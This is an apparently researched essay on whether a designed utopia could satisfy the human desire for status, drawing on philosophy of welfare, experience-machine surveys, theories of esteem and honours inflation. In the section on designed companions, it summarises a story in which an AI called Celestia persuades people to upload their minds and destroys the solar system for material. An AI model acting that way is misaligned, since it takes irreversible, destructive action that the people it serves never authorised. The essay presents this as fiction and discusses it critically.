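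Other critics object to how the maker treats designed servants. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, argues that designing AIs with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. Petersen's defenders could reply that people don't choose their original desires either, since many come from evolution and their parents. But parents who raise a musical child usually let her give up the violin. Bartek Chomanski concedes in *What's Wrong with Designing People to Serve?* (2019) that obedient artificial servants might do more good than harm, but he thinks anyone who builds them shows the vice of manipulativeness. His charge seems to apply even more to someone who builds admirers. Bringing up a child to love music may do her a favour, but a father who brings her up to worship him is using her to flatter himself.

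An essay in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2022) asks what is wrong with servitude when the master is benevolent and never harms anybody. It draws its answer from neo-republicanism, a body of political theory that defines freedom as nobody having arbitrary power over you. The servant of a kind master still depends on the master's goodwill and has good reason to keep him pleased. A created critic whose owner can delete or rewrite it is in the same position. The owner, in turn, can never be sure that the critic's praise is candid, because the critic has so much to fear from her.

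The conditions that would make a critic's life acceptable to Schwitzgebel and Garza would therefore also make the critic's praise more valuable. A designer could give the critic legal equality, a secure existence and a love of music, and let it form its own opinions and leave if it lost interest. Self-respect doesn't require wanting to outrank others, so the designer could leave that desire out and avoid adding new competitors for status. The violinist could then win real esteem from someone who was nobody's inferior. But some critics would dislike her playing and others would lose interest in music, so a utopia that made critics under these conditions couldn't guarantee anyone admiration.

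### Companions made to measure

*Friendship Is Optimal* (2012), a fan fiction story based on the cartoon *My Little Pony* and published under the name Iceman, explores what might happen if a designer keeps the guarantee and still gives the companions full minds. A games company builds an artificial intelligence called Celestia to run an online world, with the goal of satisfying people's values "through friendship and ponies". Celestia persuades people to let her scan their brains and move their minds permanently into the game. She gives each person a world made to suit them and fills it with ponies she has created to keep them company.

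The main character, David, becomes a pony called Light Sparks and lives with Butterscotch, whose character suits his. The story presents the created ponies as people who enjoy their lives, not as puppets. Celestia cares for their values too, so they aren't underpeople either. This is probably why so many readers disagree about whether the ending is happy, even though Celestia also destroys the rest of the solar system for its material.

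Butterscotch's affection is sincere, and she may have excellent reasons for it. If Light Sparks is patient and clever, she can notice this and esteem him for it. But Celestia can choose among countless possible minds, so she can find one who would sincerely esteem almost anybody. Light Sparks can learn from her choice of Butterscotch what Celestia wanted for him, but not how he compares with other people or whether an independent stranger would like him.

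Like Celestia, a human matchmaker introduces people who are likely to admire each other, and few would call the resulting esteem false. But the matchmaker chooses among people who already have friends and plans of their own, and either partner can leave for somebody else. Celestia designs the partner, her surroundings and everyone else she is likely to meet. Schwitzgebel and Garza would ask whether Butterscotch could come to prefer other company, and whether Celestia would let her go if her leaving made Light Sparks unhappy.

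Companions like these might make human admirers harder to find. A commenter on the forum post *We ideally want to move reality closer to the efficient frontier* thinks hardly anyone would spend long periods with existing humans when they could have people "made bespoke for them". People in the experiments on empathy still chose a human more often than not, but they were choosing a single reply rather than a companion for life. If the commenter is right, anyone who wanted other humans' esteem would have to compete for their attention with companions made to please them.

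## When is satisfying the desire for status deception or wireheading?

Someone who gave up that competition and settled for companions made to please her might feel more admired than anyone alive today. Whether her life would lack anything depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it. Philosophers often test theories about this with two stories, one about a machine and one about a businessman.

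Nozick's experience machine can give people any experience they choose. In his 1989 version, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, a person plugs in for life and forgets that she did, so the knowledge can't spoil her pleasure. A violinist could hear the best judges in the world cheer her playing, although neither the judges nor the playing would be real. Nozick asks readers to assume that the machine works and that nobody outside needs them. He thinks most people would still refuse to plug in, because they care about more than how life feels from the inside.

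Plugging into an experience machine would take away a person's friends, work and surroundings all at once, so her refusal doesn't show which of these she would miss. The philosopher Shelly Kagan compares two lives that differ only in other people's attitudes. In the first, a successful businessman dies content, believing that his family loves him and that his colleagues and community respect him, but they are all pretending because they want something from him. The second man's life feels exactly the same, but his family and colleagues are sincere. Most readers think the second man had the better life.

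### Did the businessman have a good life?

In *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues sort theories of welfare into three groups. According to hedonism, a life is good for someone if pleasant experiences outweigh unpleasant ones. Kagan's two men had the same experiences, so hedonists have to say their lives were equally good for them.

According to desire-satisfaction theories, a person's life goes well if he gets what he wants. The businessman wanted respect, not just the belief that he had it, so his life went worse than he thought. If he had wanted only to feel respected, he would have lost nothing. Many philosophers who hold such a theory count only the desires a person would have if fully informed. For example, someone who mistakes liquid soap for lemonade wants to drink it, but she is no better off if she does.

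Objective-list theorists think some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. *The Elements of Well-Being* lists pleasure, knowledge of important matters, friendship, significant achievement and autonomy. The businessman had pleasure and, if he built a good company, achievement. He lacked friendship and didn't know how the people closest to him felt. Esteem isn't on this list, though Bronsteen and colleagues say an objective list might include public acclaim.

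Hedonists can reply that readers are judging something other than the businessman's welfare. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer say this about a similar pair of lives, in which one person writes a great novel and makes scientific discoveries while the other only has the experience of doing so in a machine. Readers may prefer the first life because that person does the world some good. This reply works less well against Kagan, because the businessman may have done as much good as the respected man. But readers may be angry with the businessman's family and mistake their anger for a judgement about how his life went.

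Hedonists can also point out that choosing the honest life sacrifices no pleasure, since the two lives contain equal amounts. Even a reader who is 95 per cent sure that hedonism is true should choose the honest life, because there is a 5 per cent chance that honesty makes it better. Her choice is therefore very weak evidence against hedonism.

People also have good practical reasons to hate being deceived. Deceivers often slip up, and a man with false friends will have nobody to help him if his business fails. A lifetime of avoiding such risks could make readers dislike deception even when a philosopher stipulates that the man never finds out. These replies are respectable, but a hedonist must still accept that if her friends were pretending, it would harm her only once it affected how she felt.

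### Would people plug in?

Philosophers long treated people's refusal to plug into Nozick's experience machine as a decisive objection to hedonism. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), the philosopher Dan Weijers reports that 66 of the 79 first-year students he asked (84 per cent) preferred reality.

In 2010, Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by asking people to imagine that they were already in a machine and could leave. Each version of the story had 24 participants. When real life meant a maximum-security prison, only 3 of the 24 chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this 13 per cent as the result for reversed machines in general, but few people would choose prison under any theory. The result was more surprising when real life meant being a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about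 Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) reports that participants split evenly, although leaving would have given them both riches and reality.

De Brigard's explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Weijers compares it to an experiment in which students received a mug or a chocolate bar at random, and only about 10 per cent swapped when they could. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard 2025) gives risk aversion as another possible explanation. The philosopher Basil Smith objected that people leaving the machine would also lose all their relationships. Someone who stays for her friends has a reason to stay, even if she is wrong about what they are.

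Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking what would be best for a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine. About 55 per cent chose the machine, roughly 40 percentage points more than for Nozick's original story. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, attributes 16 points of this increase to removing distracting details from the story, 12 to choosing for a stranger instead of oneself, and 12 to the stranger's earlier time in a machine.

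Nozick's offer was refused by 84 per cent of participants. If the divided life is the only change that corrects for status quo bias, the bias explains about 12 of those 84 percentage points, or one refusal in seven. Choosing for a stranger may also weaken people's attachment to the life they know, which would raise the figure to 24 points. Either way, status quo bias explains a minority of the refusals, although Weijers had called it the best explanation in an earlier paper. About 45 per cent still preferred reality after all the changes.

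In a newer survey, Weijers asked 140 American adults about a machine that serves one person, and 42 per cent said they should accept a permanent place in it. He told another 101 people that their family and friends had all moved into separate machines, and 68 per cent of this group said they should accept. Many people may therefore value reality for the sake of the people in it, which would fit a desire for real esteem. But a hedonist can also explain the result, because anyone who stayed outside would miss her family, while the machine would give her a convincing imitation of their company.

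Other surveys asked about lives like the businessman's. In an early study by Daniel Haybron, described in *The Folk Concept of Happiness, Revisted* (2009), participants judged that a man with badly mistaken beliefs about his life was happy but lacked well-being. But Kneer and Haybron (2024), in *Happiness and well-being*, later found that people's use of "happy", "doing well" and "good life" depended far more on a person's state of mind than on outside conditions. In one of their stories, a cheerful man doesn't know that his family and friends despise him. The deception affected participants' judgements of whether he had a good life more than whether he was happy, but his cheerfulness mattered most for both.

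Bronsteen and colleagues asked 1,253 people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well life had gone for a man called Richard. Each participant read one version of his story, in which he was a painter, an investor or a footballer.

| What varied | Rating when high | Rating when low |
|---|---|---|
| Richard's happiness | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| His success | 6.7 | 5.4 |
| Whether he had wanted this career | 6.5 | 5.6 |

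The least successful painter was almost unknown, and the few people who knew his work thought poorly of it. On average, participants still thought life had gone fairly well for the unsuccessful Richards, who were happy. Unhappiness lowered the ratings about twice as much as failure did. Participants evidently thought both success and feelings matter, so the results don't fit pure hedonism either. But they were judging a stranger, and might feel differently about losing the respect of their own colleagues.

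### Deception, self-deception and wireheading

There are several ways a person can feel esteemed without being esteemed, and a designer would need to deal with each differently. One is deception, in which someone else gives her a false belief about who esteems her or for what. This happened to the businessman, and it happens to a player whose friends admire her for beating bots that everyone takes for people.

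Brennan's *Self-esteem and social esteem* uses an example about a seminar to show that praise can be undeserved without being deceptive. A speaker overhears her host call her paper mediocre, and later he praises it extravagantly over drinks. She can hardly enjoy the praise, because she knows he doesn't mean it. Suppose instead that she notices a serious flaw in the paper during questions, but her host misses it and sincerely thinks the paper is excellent. She has his esteem and may enjoy it, though she knows she doesn't deserve it.

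People who deceive themselves often do it by choosing what to think about. A violinist might remember every compliment and forget every bad review. She could judge each performance she remembers accurately and still overrate her playing, because she has left so many out. Brennan cites many studies in which people overrate themselves. In one, 68 per cent of teaching staff at the University of Nebraska put themselves in the top quarter of teachers. Some psychologists think such mild illusions are good for mental health, though others dispute it.

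Wireheading doesn't require a false belief. The violinist could take a pill that gives her the feeling of a standing ovation while knowing that nobody has clapped. The experience machine adds deception, since its users forget that they are in it. When Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with an experience pill, which changes how people feel but not what they perceive, the share of people in favour rose from 29 to 53 per cent. When Inglis asked participants at a Chinese university about a future in which every sentient being was attached to a machine producing pure pleasure, only 5.3 per cent thought it was good. The two results aren't directly comparable, but people may object less to an artificial feeling if the rest of life continues.

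A designer can end deception by telling people the facts. This won't end wireheading, because someone who knowingly takes a pill to feel high-status already has the facts.

### Five tests for real esteem

Brennan and Pettit's (2004) simplest example has one person who does something and another who observes it and spontaneously forms a favourable or unfavourable attitude. In *The Hidden Economy of Esteem*, Brennan and Pettit (2000) emphasise that the observer can choose whether to pay attention, but not whether what she notices will impress her. So nobody can sell esteem or give it as a present. A critic who takes a bribe from a musician can give her kind words but not esteem. He can still help her honestly by listening to her, recommending her to others or inviting her into his circle.

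Brennan and Pettit also think that esteem is partly comparative. In places where most dog owners clean up after their dogs, an owner who does so gets little credit, and one who doesn't gets more blame than he would elsewhere. The residents of a utopia full of considerate people might therefore get less esteem for being considerate than its designer expected.

This account suggests five tests for whether a person who feels esteemed has what she wants:

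1. Somebody judges her. The experience machine fails this test if it contains no other minds.
2. The judge could have judged otherwise. An artificial admirer fails if its maker guaranteed its praise in advance.
3. She has the quality the judge admires. The seminar speaker with the flawed paper fails, although her host is sincere.
4. The judge is competent to recognise that quality. An uncle who judges violinists by their posture may be right about a good one, but only by luck.
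5. She would still be satisfied if she knew all the facts. The businessman presumably wouldn't have been.

The requirements that there be a judge and that the judge be free to judge otherwise come directly from Brennan and Pettit's account of esteem. Esteem is well founded when the person has the quality and the judge is competent, but it can exist without these conditions. The remaining test concerns what the person wants, and it can fail even when the esteem is real and deserved. For example, if a violinist would be miserable to learn that her admirers think even more highly of a rival, she wanted rank as well as esteem.

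Theories of welfare differ over which of these tests matter in themselves.

| Test | Hedonism | Desire satisfaction | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody judges her | Drop | Keep if she wants esteem, not just the feeling | Keep if esteem is on the list |
| The judge could have judged otherwise | Drop | Keep if she wants esteem, not just the feeling | Keep if esteem is on the list |
| She has the quality | Drop | Keep if she wants to deserve the esteem | Keep if the quality is an achievement |
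| The judge is competent | Drop | Keep if she wants good judges' opinion | Drop, unless only informed esteem is on the list |
| She would be satisfied if she knew all the facts | Drop | Keep, if only informed desires count | Drop |

A hedonist might still use all five tests as safety checks, because deserved esteem is less likely to disappear when people learn more. An objective-list theorist can drop the last test because she thinks friendship and achievement are good even for someone they leave dissatisfied.

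For desire theorists, much depends on whether people want to deserve praise or only to receive it. Adam Smith thought people want both, but that the desire to be praiseworthy is stronger in any well-formed mind. Brennan doubts this and cites a study of a women's public lavatory in New York, where about 80 per cent washed their hands if someone else was there but only 40 per cent did if they were alone. Many of them seem to have cared more about looking clean than about being clean. The study is good evidence that observers matter, but weaker evidence about ambitions people take seriously, such as mastering the violin, which many violinists practise alone for hours.

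### Friedman's favourite circles

People can choose which of the opinions they care about to think about most. In *Subjective Status or Fooling Our Genes*, Friedman says that he is very important in some circles, moderately important in others and entirely unimportant in the rest, which he spends little time thinking about. He argues that evolution made people want status because status once helped them have children. Enjoying status that brings no such advantage is much like using contraception, because the person gets the pleasure without the reproduction it evolved to promote.

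Genes have no beliefs, so fooling them in this way is deception only if Friedman also fools himself. In one of his examples, he introduced himself to a leading figure in the open-source software movement, who turned out to know his work, and Friedman suddenly became one of the important people in the room. This seems to pass all five tests. The leading figure was a real person who might have been unimpressed, knew work that Friedman had actually done, and was presumably able to judge it. There is no sign that any hidden fact would have spoiled Friedman's pleasure.

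In another example, Friedman gets a little extra status among bridge players because his brother-in-law is one of the world's best. Brennan and Pettit describe how esteem can pass by association from a distinguished person to those around him. Friedman fails the test of having the admired quality, since the skill is his brother-in-law's. But nobody is deceiving him, because he knows exactly where the extra status comes from.

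Selective attention is harder to assess. Suppose someone ranks at the 90th percentile in two circles and at the 30th in eight others, so that her average percentile is 42. If she gives half her attention to the two good circles, her attention-weighted average rises to 60. She can enjoy those circles more without making any mistake, but she would be wrong to conclude that she ranks above average across all ten. Smith warned about people who turn away from facts that would make them think badly of themselves, and Brennan adds that individually correct judgements must also add up to a fair overall assessment.

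The test of knowing all the facts separates the two cases. Friedman openly says that he is unimportant in many circles, and this doesn't seem to bother him. Someone who couldn't bear to hear all her rankings would be avoiding the facts. Brennan and Pettit consider it entirely proper for people to spend time with those who share their values and tend to think well of them. But a person who joins a circle only because its members are easily impressed will probably fail the test of competence.

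### Hanson on wealth and importance

The economist Robin Hanson suggests in *We Moderns Are Status-Mad* that people across whole societies have come to feel more important than they are, without anyone choosing it. Before the industrial revolution, average wealth differed little between societies over the long run, so a person's absolute wealth was a good guide to her relative standing. Evolution could therefore have made people judge their standing by what they owned rather than by comparison with others. Industrial growth then made most people rich by ancestral standards, so by this measure they all seemed to have high status. Hanson applies the idea only to standing in the wider community, because people have better evidence of where they stand among their associates.

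Hanson thinks his hypothesis explains why people in rich societies live longer, fight less, have fewer children and spend more time on education and politics. These trends are weak evidence, because each has other possible explanations. One reader replied that people who aren't in danger of starving have less reason to kill for property, whatever they believe about their status. The same reader mentioned a theory that poor people in rich countries overeat because they feel low in status, which would mean relative position still affects them. Hill and Buss's students also paid close attention to relative income, but they were comparing themselves with peers, and Hanson allows that people have better evidence about their peers.

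If Hanson is right, the feeling of importance fails the first two tests, because it depends on possessions rather than on anyone's judgement. It also fails the test of having the quality, because making everyone richer doesn't change the average person's rank. The question of the judge's competence doesn't apply, because there is no judge.

Hanson calls the effect an overestimate, which makes it a false belief, though one that nobody planted. If so, people who learned the truth should stop feeling so important. But most people in rich countries already know that many others are rich too. Some may feel important anyway, just as a stick in water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. The effect would then be closer to wireheading, with possessions in place of the pill. It would pass the last test only if these people were content with a feeling they knew had nothing to do with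 their real standing.

Growing wealth could make the citizens of a utopia feel more important, which a hedonist might welcome if the feeling is pleasant. But it could also make them want status more. Hanson expects people who think they have high status to work harder for more of it, which fits the experiments in which people assigned high status came to care more about receiving it.

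## Who would remain unsatisfied, and should the desire itself be changed?

If feeling important makes people want still more status, some citizens of a utopia will want more than it can supply. Others will have very little status of any kind. Separate hierarchies, small communities and games will not satisfy everyone, because they work only for people who can find something they do well and can be content with a title few outsiders have heard of.

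### People who do badly at everything

If abilities in nine status hierarchies are unrelated, a person's chance of being in the lower half of all nine is 1 in 2^9, or 1 in 512. A town of 100,000 would have about 195 such people.

Many more people would be below average in all nine hierarchies if any two abilities had a correlation of 0.5. Suppose that a person's score in each hierarchy is the sum of a shared ingredient, such as general talent, and a separate ingredient for that hierarchy, and that all ten ingredients are independent and follow the same bell curve around zero. A person is below average in all nine hierarchies only if their shortage of the shared ingredient is larger than the best of their nine separate ingredients. The shortage follows the same curve as the separate ingredients, so it has a 1 in 10 chance of being the largest of the ten. The town would then have 10,000 such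 people, and still about 2,400 with forty hierarchies. The survey by Anderson and colleagues implied a correlation of about 0.35 between people's standing in different groups, so a real town would probably fall somewhere between the two cases.

These people might do better with friends than with more contests. In *Six Struggles Surrounding Status*, Hanson separates the struggle for status, which tends to be zero-sum, from the struggle for allies. In principle everyone can have more friends, lovers and co-workers, and a person's friends may like her much more than others of the same status. They also know her well enough to notice when she improves, and can esteem her for it even if her results are still poor. But friendship probably can't fully replace esteem, because Anderson and colleagues' later review found that status matters apart from acceptance.

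### People who want to be above everyone

In *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992), Fukuyama calls the desire to be recognised as superior to others megalothymia, and the desire to be recognised as their equal isothymia. Both words come from *thymos*, the Greek term for the part of the soul that places value on things and on itself. He thinks that liberal democracy satisfies most people by recognising them as equals, but that its stability depends on giving ambitious people enough outlets.

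He sees business as the main outlet. Entrepreneurs such as Henry Ford and Andrew Carnegie could not have spent all they earned, and he thinks they wanted money mostly as a token of their ability. Business also keeps such people away from politics and the army. Alcibiades, the ambitious Athenian who led his city into a disastrous invasion of Sicily, might have done less harm if he had been trying to build the first steam engine. A utopia that abolished money and private firms, as More's did, would have to find another outlet for people like Alcibiades.

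Sport is a purer outlet because its only object, Fukuyama thinks, is to make some people winners and others losers. His best example is mountaineering, in which climbers from peaceful, prosperous countries endure hard training, disease and danger to be the first American or German up a particular peak or, once that has been done, the first to climb it without oxygen.

A title like "first American up K2" is local, since the holder need not be the first person up the mountain. Some very ambitious people evidently accept a restricted category if the achievement is hard enough and outsiders respect it. The best pear-grower in a village might not be satisfied, because few people elsewhere would be impressed. No local title would satisfy someone who insists that everybody acknowledge his superiority, and a utopia could satisfy at most one such person. If one person in 10,000 felt this way, a population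 of ten billion would include a million of them.

Fukuyama doubts that "metaphorical wars and symbolic victories" will satisfy people forever. He suspects that some will want to risk their lives in a violent struggle. As examples, he cites the crowds that demanded war in August 1914 and the French students who rebelled in 1968, whom he considers pampered and bored. These examples are suggestive, but he grants that the First World War had many other causes. He also quotes a witness in Berlin who described a sense of togetherness in the crowd, which sounds more like a wish to belong than a wish to be superior. And he sees little sign of dangerous ambition among the American law students of his day.

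A designer could still allow dangerous sports for people who need real risk. The designer would have to accept some permanent deaths, as climbing does now, because people with backup copies, like those in Doctorow's novel, would risk very little. But dangerous sports would not satisfy someone who wants other people to submit to him.

### Greater minds and larger fortunes

Other people would be unhappy because someone else was so far above them. Yudkowsky, in *Amputation of Destiny*, thinks the main flaw in Banks's Culture is its Minds, the machines that run it. He compares them to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's first Narnia book, who defeats the White Witch while the four children who are supposed to be the heroes contribute little. He asks readers to imagine having the same health, wealth and freedom without Minds taking over as the main characters, and clearly expects many to prefer it.

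Banks writes that the Culture can satisfy every desire from its own resources except the urge not to feel useless, which its citizens satisfy by helping less advanced civilisations. Yudkowsky replies that the humans "need to be needed", but the Minds don't need them and could do this work better and faster. He concludes that the humans only have roles that someone invented to give them meaning.

Being outclassed is a different problem from being useless. People still admire human chess champions although programs play better, because winning at chess meets no practical need. The esteem a doctor receives depends more on being needed, and patients whom a Mind could cure instantly would have no reason to be grateful to her. Games would therefore be a better source of esteem for the Culture's humans than useful work.

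If some minds remain at the human level, Yudkowsky suggests either keeping superintelligences off their playing field or giving these minds emotions that don't make them feel overshadowed. He would also like people alive now to grow into Minds gradually. One commenter objects that somebody will want to grow at once and will soon outclass everyone else, and finds it odd to limit her intelligence because others aren't ready for it. Another defends the Minds, arguing that human societies have always contained people who seek glory by force and that the Culture needs protection from them. Fukuyama has a similar worry, but he relies on constitutional checks and business careers rather than Minds.

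Another idea is that a world of humans, minds copied into computers, and AIs of many sizes could have weight classes, as martial arts do. Minds would compete with others that have about the same computing power, so a human comedian would not have to be funnier than a computer the size of Jupiter. People already sort themselves roughly like this. For example, a young programmer seldom competes with a billionaire, who would gain little by winning.

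Weight classes for minds might work in a formal contest, but ordinary social life has no referee to assign people to them. A person who accepts a class also has to admit that she can't rise above it. Small minds could also borrow ideas from large ones, as chess players memorise openings found by engines, and the winner might be whoever had borrowed best. Fighters already dehydrate themselves to get into a lighter class, and ambitious minds would probably find a similar way to qualify for a lower one.

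Differences in wealth could be just as extreme. Scott Alexander (2026), in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, makes fun of well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear they have only a few years to get rich before a technological singularity (runaway progress in AI) makes the existing distribution of wealth permanent. He thinks the future will most likely bring either annihilation or plenty. Even if a few oligarchs owned everything, he says, the worst case would be owning a terraformed moon in a galaxy that belongs to Dario Amodei. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10 per cent of his wealth.

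Owning a moon would lift someone out of poverty, but people who care about relative income, as most of Hill and Buss's students did, might still envy a neighbour who owned two.

Alexander advises his readers to try to be remembered instead. According to legend, St Veronica lent Jesus a cloth to wipe his face, and people have named churches and daughters after her, while nobody remembers the richest olive merchant in Jerusalem at the time. Alexander expects a vast future population to study the small generation that lived through the singularity. If a trillion people each studied one of the roughly eight billion now alive, each living person would have 125 students on average. This can't work for people born later, because if each of the trillion studied one contemporary, the average would be one student each. Being remembered also isn't the same as being esteemed, since Alexander's examples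 of lasting fame include Pontius Pilate.

### The limit on human audiences

The same arithmetic applies to any human audience. Each follow gives one person one follower, so the average number of followers equals the average number of people followed, however large the population. If each person can keep up with 100 others, the average following is 100.

Most people would have fewer than the average of 100 followers if some had many more. Suppose 1 per cent of a population of a million attracts half the attention. Those 10,000 people would have 5,000 followers each, and everybody else would have about 50.

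Live performance is more demanding. If every citizen spent every evening in an audience of 1,000, and everyone took turns on stage, each person would perform about once every 1,000 evenings, or two years and nine months. More leisure would help a little. Longer lives would help more, because people could follow different performers each year, and someone with 100 followers at a time might have 10,000 over a century. Artificial audiences would avoid this limit, though people seem to value attention less when they know it comes from a machine.

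A government could spread attention more evenly by assigning audiences at random. The violinists would get listeners, but the listeners would hear worse concerts and might not admire the performances.

### Do honours lose their value?

An honour lets someone win the respect of people who have no time to watch her, because they can rely on a judge who did. A utopia could easily create more honours, as rich countries have done for decades. The sociologist Joel Best counted 5 British and American awards for mystery novels in 1946 and about 110 in 2006, according to Inside Higher Ed's review of his book *Everyone's a Winner*. The United States presented 5 Congressional Gold Medals in the 1950s and 22 between 2000 and 2009.

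Joel Best describes a "status cycle" in *Joel Best's "Everyone's a Winner"* (Zeringue 2011). Giving ordinary people more prizes justifies new honours to distinguish the elite, and these lead to calls for more prizes for ordinary people. He thinks winners enjoy an honour largely because it seems special, so they have to ignore how many others are getting one. The sociologist Orrin Klapp, quoted in *Prize proliferation* (2009), called the danger of multiplying honours "symbolic inflation". An army can make as many medals as it likes, but this won't produce more heroism, and the medals will become less impressive.

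The loss is easy to calculate if a medal goes strictly to the best people. When a fraction p of the population receives it, the average holder outranks a fraction 1 − p/2 of everyone, and the average person without it outranks a fraction (1 − p)/2 of everyone.

| Share who receive the medal | Share the average holder outranks | Share the average non-holder outranks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.5% | 49.5% |
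| 10% | 95% | 45% |
| 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 90% | 55% | 5% |

As more people receive the medal, it distinguishes them less, and lacking it becomes a clearer sign of low standing. If nine children in ten received a football trophy, everyone on the field would know who the worst player was. Giving one to every child, Best's favourite example, at least avoids this.

Best still thinks the spread of prizes is good on the whole. According to Inside Higher Ed, he thinks people who feel short of status form new groups, which "mint status of their own" and decide who deserves respect. Friedman makes much the same case for separate status ladders. Most of the 110 mystery prizes may keep their value if each matters to a different set of readers.

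Prizes can also come to reward people for seeking them. Tristan Kennedy's review of *Everyone's a Winner* notes Best's concern about academics who game the system. Best later won his university's annual prize for scholarship. He was very pleased, but in *Status Affluence Strikes Home* he describes the thick packet of letters his colleagues had collected to support him. He says no single standard can rank scholars in different fields, so a well-organised nomination improves a scholar's chances.

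Gallus tested whether a small honour changes what people do in *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards* (2017). She worked with experienced editors of the German-language Wikipedia, which was losing many of its new volunteers. Each month from September 2012 to July 2013, she removed vandals, advertisers and other unsuitable accounts from the list of newcomers, which left about 370, and chose 150 at random to receive an award called the Edelweiss with Star. The award was a picture and a message on the winner's personal discussion page, and an official page also listed the winners. It brought no money and could hardly help anyone's career, because editors mostly use pseudonyms.

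The analysis covered 4,007 newcomers. In the month after the award, 42 per cent of those who received it were active, compared with 35 per cent of those who did not. Winners were also more likely to edit articles (36 per cent against 32) and to discuss articles with other editors (19 per cent against 13). The difference in general activity lasted for a year, falling from five percentage points in the first quarter to three in the fourth, and then became too small to distinguish from chance.

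The award encouraged people to stay, but Gallus did not measure whether they felt esteemed. Several winners wrote that they were happy to have their work recognised. Only 94 winners, about 6 per cent, displayed the award on their own user page, so for most it may have been more of a welcome than a mark of rank. Gallus suggests several possible reasons for people staying, including a stronger sense of belonging, but does not try to separate them.

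The honour also looked more selective than it was. Winners read in their message that there had been over 4,000 newcomers that month, which implies that fewer than 4 per cent won. But about 40 per cent of those who passed the screening won, and nobody told them that a lottery had decided it. One winner thanked his mentor for helping with the article he thought had earned the prize, though nobody had judged it better than the work of the 220 or so newcomers who had passed the same screening and lost the draw.

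Gallus warns that the value of awards depends on their rarity, but she never varied how many people won. The newcomers who missed out probably didn't know the award existed, so she couldn't measure their disappointment. A better test for a utopia would be to give the award to 5 per cent of suitable newcomers in one group, 40 per cent in another and all of them in a third, and tell everyone the true figure.

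### Equal standing

A utopia could put less effort into supplying status and more into making low status harmless. Rawls has a further reason for basing self-respect on equal citizenship. He points out that if people value one another according to relative wealth, anyone who rises lowers someone else, so a society can't cooperate to improve everyone's self-respect.

In *The Pecking Order* (2023), the philosopher Niko Kolodny argues that many complaints about the state, employers and discrimination are really complaints about being another person's inferior. People can become inferior in this sense when others have more power or authority, or receive greater regard simply for who they are. Such differences are less objectionable if they are limited in scope, easy to escape or subject to control from below. An orchestra's leader can tell the twentieth violinist how to bow a passage without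 becoming her superior outside the orchestra.

Equal standing in this sense would help people who do badly by every standard, because nobody could order them about or ignore their claims, but it wouldn't give them esteem. Fukuyama also expects people to rebel against being undifferentiated members of a universal state, and considers the state's recognition impersonal. He thinks clubs, churches and unions do better, because their members recognise one another for particular qualities.

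Institutions can also reduce the advantages of status. Patients often choose a doctor by her reputation because they can't see her results. Hanson recommends publishing track records or paying by results, so that a doctor's prestige would matter less. This would help good doctors who aren't well known. But published records would also rank doctors, and the one at the bottom might find that harder to bear than obscurity.

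### Changing the desire

Extra honours and larger audiences can't satisfy everyone who wants to come first, because only one person can. Changing what people want could help any number of the others stop minding that they didn't.

Anderson and Hildreth estimate that people give relative standing a weight of .52 and their own level of respect a weight of .48, which gives a rough idea of how much changing the desire could help. If satisfaction follows those weights and everyone's level of respect rises by one point, each person gains only .48 of what she would have gained by rising alone. Lowering the weight on relative standing to .2 would increase this to .8. The designer could do this by weakening the wish to have more esteem than other people, without removing the desire for esteem.

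Upbringing already shapes the desire for status to some extent. In Fukuyama's account, Plato thought *thymos* was neither good nor bad in itself and had to be trained to serve the common good. Anderson's team found that people accept a lower rank when they think their group expects it, so customs probably influence how much rank people want. But children on Le Guin's Anarres learn not to show off, and some still grow up to seek status, like the physicist Sabul, who takes credit for other people's work.

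Technology might change the desire further. Nave and colleagues (2018) gave 243 men either testosterone gel or a placebo, and those given testosterone more strongly preferred brands associated with high social rank. This suggests that biology affects the strength of at least one part of the desire. It doesn't show that a drug could safely weaken it, and preferring a high-status brand is very different from wanting to be the best violinist in the world.

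If a violinist who had always wanted to be the best took such a drug, she would no longer be unhappy about coming twentieth, but the drug would have removed her desire without satisfying it. The rulers in Huxley's *Brave New World* go further and condition people never to want a higher place. Kojève thought that people with nothing left to struggle for would live like animals, and Fukuyama illustrates this with a dog that sleeps in the sun and doesn't worry that its career has stagnated.

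The violinist could reply that besides being the best, she wants to enjoy music and be glad when her friends play well, and that envy may prevent both. If she chooses the drug for these reasons, she is giving up one aim for the sake of others, as people do when they try to overcome jealousy. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster distinguishes deliberate changes like this from adaptive preferences, which form unnoticed when people can't have what they want, as when the fox in the fable decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

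Her consent would be less convincing if the people above her kept recommending the drug. People at the bottom would be most likely to take it, and those at the top would then keep their places with less opposition. The drug could also put her at a disadvantage as long as status still brought partners or influence, since she would stop competing for them while others continued. A fairer policy would make sure that low rank had few practical consequences before offering the drug, and would let people reverse the change.

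Fukuyama objects more broadly that a civilisation in which nobody wanted to be recognised as better than others would have little art or intellectual life, poor government and second-rate technology, and could not defend itself against more ambitious neighbours. The military point matters only if there are such neighbours. His own book contains a counterexample on art and science, since he quotes Tocqueville, who could not believe that love of fame alone would have driven Pascal to the work he did. If many great artists and scientists care more about the work than about outdoing one another, a society could weaken the wish for rank and lose less than Fukuyama fears. It would probably still lose something, because rivalry drives some people to practise.

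Designers could avoid interfering with anyone's existing aims by limiting changes in desire to newly created people. Yudkowsky allows that new minds might have emotions that let them live happily beside greater ones, while people already alive stay as they are. A commenter on his essay proposes creating many new people with little interest in status, so that everyone alive today could be impressive within their own community. This might satisfy someone who wants admiration but disappoint someone who wants rank, because people who don't care about winning can still play the violin better than she does. The commenter would also give some of the new people false memories and make them glad about it when they found out, which raises the same worries as creating an admirer whose feelings are chosen in advance.

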